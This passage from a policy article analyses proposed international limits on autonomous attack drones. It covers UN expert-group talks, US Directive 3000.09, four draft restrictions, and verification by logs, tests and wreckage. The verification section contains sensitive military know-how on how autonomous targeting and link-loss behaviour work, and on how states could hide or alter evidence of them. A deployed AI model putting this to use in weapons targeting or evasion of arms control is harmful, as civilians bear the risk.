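States frustrated with the current talks can negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would not need Russian or American consent, but the treaty would bind only the states that joined. Russia and the United States joined neither of the earlier treaties. Ukraine joined the landmine treaty but moved to leave it in 2025, during its war with Russia. South Africa, South Korea and India warned in September against splitting the talks between forums, and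 Russia called other forums counterproductive.

### What Washington, Moscow and Kyiv require

US Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve most of them before formal development begins, and a similar panel to approve them again before troops receive them. The reviewers check, among other things, whether realistic tests show the weapon works as intended and whether it will finish its attacks within the area and time the commander intended. A weapon that can't do this should stop or ask the operator for further instructions.

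A target-lock drone needs this review only if it can also select targets itself. Some supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against attack are exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need, which a country fighting for its survival could probably claim for almost any drone.

The directive's first version, from 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft to be built so that, if communications failed, they wouldn't attack targets that an operator hadn't already selected. Ordinary target lock meets that rule, but the interceptors that attack by themselves when jamming cuts the link don't.

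No revision of the 2023 version appears to be public. Congress requires the department to report any change within 30 days, so a new version would be hard to keep secret for long. But the directive is an internal policy, which the department can rewrite without a vote in Congress.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI and that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions. He also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of attacks. He considered human control important for complying with the law but said each state should decide what form it takes. Under that approach, Russia could choose a petrol station as a target before launch and treat that as sufficient control, and no other state could cite a rule against it.

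The US delegate was less blunt, praising the agreed text on control and judgment and asking for more work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily exchanging information about their practice. That exchange could be useful if armies disclosed their error rates and test methods, but they have little reason to disclose bad ones voluntarily.

In March 2025, CSIS found that Ukraine had published no legal definition or binding rule, and it doesn't appear to have published one since. Ukrainian officials say the country doesn't field weapons that attack without human involvement, though its former defence minister has acknowledged tests. A stated position is easier to change than a rule, and it leaves developers without answers to practical questions, such as whether a drone may search for a second truck after losing the first.

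Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires Russia and Ukraine to check whether a new weapon would break international law, but it does not require them to publish the result.

### Four proposed limits

Most of the proposed rules apply only to autonomous weapons. They would permit target lock and attacks on targets that the system suggests and a person approves, because a person has chosen the target in both cases. They differ mainly in how much autonomous target selection they would allow.

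| Proposal | Target lock | Software proposes, operator approves | Autonomous target selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unforeseeable effects | Permitted | Permitted | If the user can foresee and limit the effects |
| Ban on targeting people | Permitted, even against a soldier | Permitted, even against a soldier | Against objects only |
| Limits on target type, area and duration | Permitted | Permitted | Within the limits |
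| Duty to supervise | Permitted, unless the duty covers all drones | Permitted, with the same exception after the link fails | Only while someone can intervene |

*Unforeseeable effects.* According to the ICRC, the expert group's July draft prohibited attacks with autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. This is the easiest proposal for governments to accept, because it largely restates the ban on indiscriminate attacks. It also covers the effects of an attack rather than a particular technology, so new software wouldn't make it obsolete.

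An effect can be foreseeable but unacceptable. For example, a commander may know that about half of the vehicles the software picks on a certain road will be civilian. The word "limit" therefore provides the protection, because it requires that the commander be able to keep civilian harm down as well as predict it.

Governments also disagree about how much foresight to require. Ireland suggested edits to the paragraph on human control, and another delegation wanted to keep the word "anticipated" in that paragraph's reference to effects. According to a United Nations transcript, that delegation argued that legality depends on what an attacker could expect beforehand and doesn't require perfect prediction. This is a correct statement of the law, but the accuracy of a commander's expectations depends on testing. Because the final text no longer mentions reliability and predictability, a state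 could more easily claim that it anticipated a drone's effects without having measured how often its software mistakes a delivery van for an army truck.

The ICRC wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or that have a target profile representing people. The wording closely follows the landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The draft before the group's last session did not include this ban, and the ICRC was still asking for it in November. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots wants the same prohibition.

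The main argument for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people is that software has great difficulty recognising when someone is surrendering or seriously wounded. The ICRC adds that police could adopt such weapons, although human rights law allows them to use lethal force only as a last resort. The UN human rights office warned that armed groups and criminals might also get them. A gang would have much more use for a drone that targets people than for one that targets tanks.

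The ban would rule out attacks like the alleged one on soldiers near Chasiv Yar. It would allow autonomous attacks on trucks, even though these would often kill the driver. Software could therefore attack a truck with a soldier at the wheel, but not the same soldier on foot. This distinction has some basis, because soldiers can get away from a vehicle that might be targeted, which they couldn't do if the target were their own bodies.

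Armies have a stronger objection, which is that a defender with no working links would have to give up autonomous drones against infantry, who often attack on foot in small groups. Motorcycles would also be hard to classify. A motorcycle is an object, but the software detects it with a rider on top, so a developer could describe a profile that mostly finds people as a vehicle profile. Unless states settle such cases in the text, armies will settle them in their own favour.

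*Target type, area and duration.* The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would rule out letting software target a bus because soldiers had been using it, and almost certainly propane tanks at a petrol station. Earlier drafts by the chair of the GGE on LAWS, including the one the group discussed in December 2025, contained the restriction, but it was gone by July.

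The limit would also exclude some vehicles in supply convoys. An army truck built for military use could qualify as a target, but an ordinary lorry driven by soldiers could not. Autonomous selection is hardest to replace for attacks on convoys far behind the front, so this limit would hinder armies more than a ban on unforeseeable effects. It would also protect the most civilians, because those ordinary lorries look like civilian ones.

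Limiting the search area reduces the number of civilian vehicles that the software could mistake for targets. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and the software wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles. The chance that it flags at least one is about 10 per cent in a search area of 2 square kilometres and about 92 per cent in 50 square kilometres. Longer searches also increase the risk, because a drone that waits for an hour encounters vehicles that weren't there when the crew planned the attack.

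A single limit on search area wouldn't suit every place, because fifty square kilometres of empty sea may be safer to search than one street in a town. It is better to make commanders set and justify limits for each attack, which the US directive already does to some extent. These limits are fairly simple to program as a boundary and a timer. But a drone that receives false satellite signals could search the wrong village while its own record shows it inside the permitted area.

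States could also apply a time limit to target lock, to address Ireland's concern that the pilot's decision goes out of date. A drone that had to abandon its attack 30 seconds after losing the link could still fly 750 m at 25 m/s, enough to reach a parked truck from 500 m but not from 1 km. The limit would prevent a long chase into a village, and target lock would keep most of its value if pilots usually lose the link close to the target.

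*Supervision.* The ICRC recommended in 2021 that people supervise autonomous weapons and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Unlike an area limit or target profile, a supervisor can notice villagers who arrive after launch. The rule would allow a drone to select a truck to attack on its own, as long as a person monitors it through a working link.

The rule removes much of the reason for building a drone that selects its own targets, since armies want autonomous selection mainly for attacks after the link has failed. Supporters might reply that the rule is meant to do this. Critics can answer that it would forbid fairly safe attacks, such as a Harpy's on warships far from any civilians, while allowing one person to supervise more drones than they can follow. If two drones begin their final 300 m together at 25 m/s, the supervisor has 12 seconds for both.

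If states extended the duty to supervise to all drones and required it until impact, target lock would become unlawful in the situation it was made for, and so would many homing missiles. Hardly any army would accept that, and governments would probably respond by defining supervision so loosely that launching the weapon satisfied it. Italy's delegate said in September that the agreed text lets people exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly", which could already be read that way.

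Of the four, the restriction to objects that are military by nature, combined with limits on place and time, would probably do the most to protect civilians on the roads behind the front. The ban on targeting people does more to protect soldiers who are trying to surrender, so neither measure replaces the other.

### Checking which software a drone used

Arms control treaties usually count large objects, such as missiles in silos, but an inspector who opens two FPV drones may be unable to tell which one only follows a target its pilot has marked and which one picks targets itself. The difference may be one program or even one setting, which a crew could change between the inspection and the launch.

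Even inspecting the right program might not be enough. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the parts that identify and validate a target may change with the circumstances in a network of sensors, computers and weapons. The agreed UN definition covers any "combination" of components "operating together". A computer at the command post could, for example, choose a truck and send the target to a drone that has only target lock. The drone would pass the inspection even though no person had chosen the truck.

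Logs help show whether a person chose the target. When a pilot marks a truck, the ground station can save the video frame, the position of the mark, who pressed the button and when the link failed. This record survives the explosion because it is stored on the ground. If a state had to keep one for every strike, a missing record would be a reason to investigate. If a drone never had a link, there would be no human mark to record.

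However, the army under investigation would hold the records and could alter them. It could make later changes detectable by depositing a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a neutral body. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it no longer matches if anyone edits the file. It wouldn't show the neutral body where the crews were or how they worked. But the method can't expose a log that was false from the start, and an army under fire may lose records by accident. Logs are therefore most useful to commanders and courts in a state that wants to know what its own drones did.

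Inspectors could test whether a drone can select targets itself by cutting the link before anyone marks a target and seeing whether the drone attacks a dummy truck. An attack would show that it can, but if the drone doesn't attack, inspectors learn only how that version behaved with those settings on that day. Tests can also measure how often the software chooses a civilian vehicle.

Updates can make the results of legal reviews and tests out of date. France's delegate listed legal reviews of modified systems and the technical features of tests among the subjects that the expert group had left unresolved. A workable rule might require a new review when an update changes how the drone finds or chooses targets, but not when it improves the battery display. States would then have to trust one another to say which kind of update they had installed.

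Wreckage is the only one of these sources that an opponent can examine without permission. It gives the best evidence of physical facts, such as a missing receiver or cable. Code can reveal more, as it did in Zaporizhzhia, but Russia could hide the code in future by encrypting the module.

States could require a working communications link on every attack drone that recognises targets. The rule would also cover some drones that only use a camera to reach coordinates chosen by people, and it would allow a drone whose link worked while nobody was watching. Still, it would be much easier to check than a promise about software, because a breach would be visible in the debris.

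Weak verification doesn't rule out a treaty. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and such lasers haven't become a normal weapon. But armies gave up little by forgoing them. An army that could hit convoys beyond the reach of any control link would have much more reason to cheat, and more reason to suspect that its enemy was cheating.

### Official reaction to the Zaporizhzhia strike

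No government appears to have published a formal diplomatic response to the July strike, though Ukrainian officers and advisers have commented on it. None of the first 13 delegations to discuss the expert group's report in September, about two weeks after The New York Times published the investigators' findings, mentioned Zaporizhzhia. Those delegations included Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France.

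The delegates could have accepted the findings and still stayed silent, because the meeting was about a report and a future mandate, and those who needed Russia's agreement had a reason not to accuse it. Campaigners spoke more generally. Human Rights Watch cited growing reports that armies were already using autonomous weapons, and the director of Stop Killer Robots made the same point after the November conference.

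Ukraine could still give the module's code to independent experts or to the UN commission that investigated the attacks around Kherson. If they confirmed that the software could select a propane tank as a target, other governments would have to respond to a documented weapon instead of a newspaper report. Sharing the code would also raise questions about Ukraine's own tests in Crimea, which may be one reason for Kyiv to hesitate.
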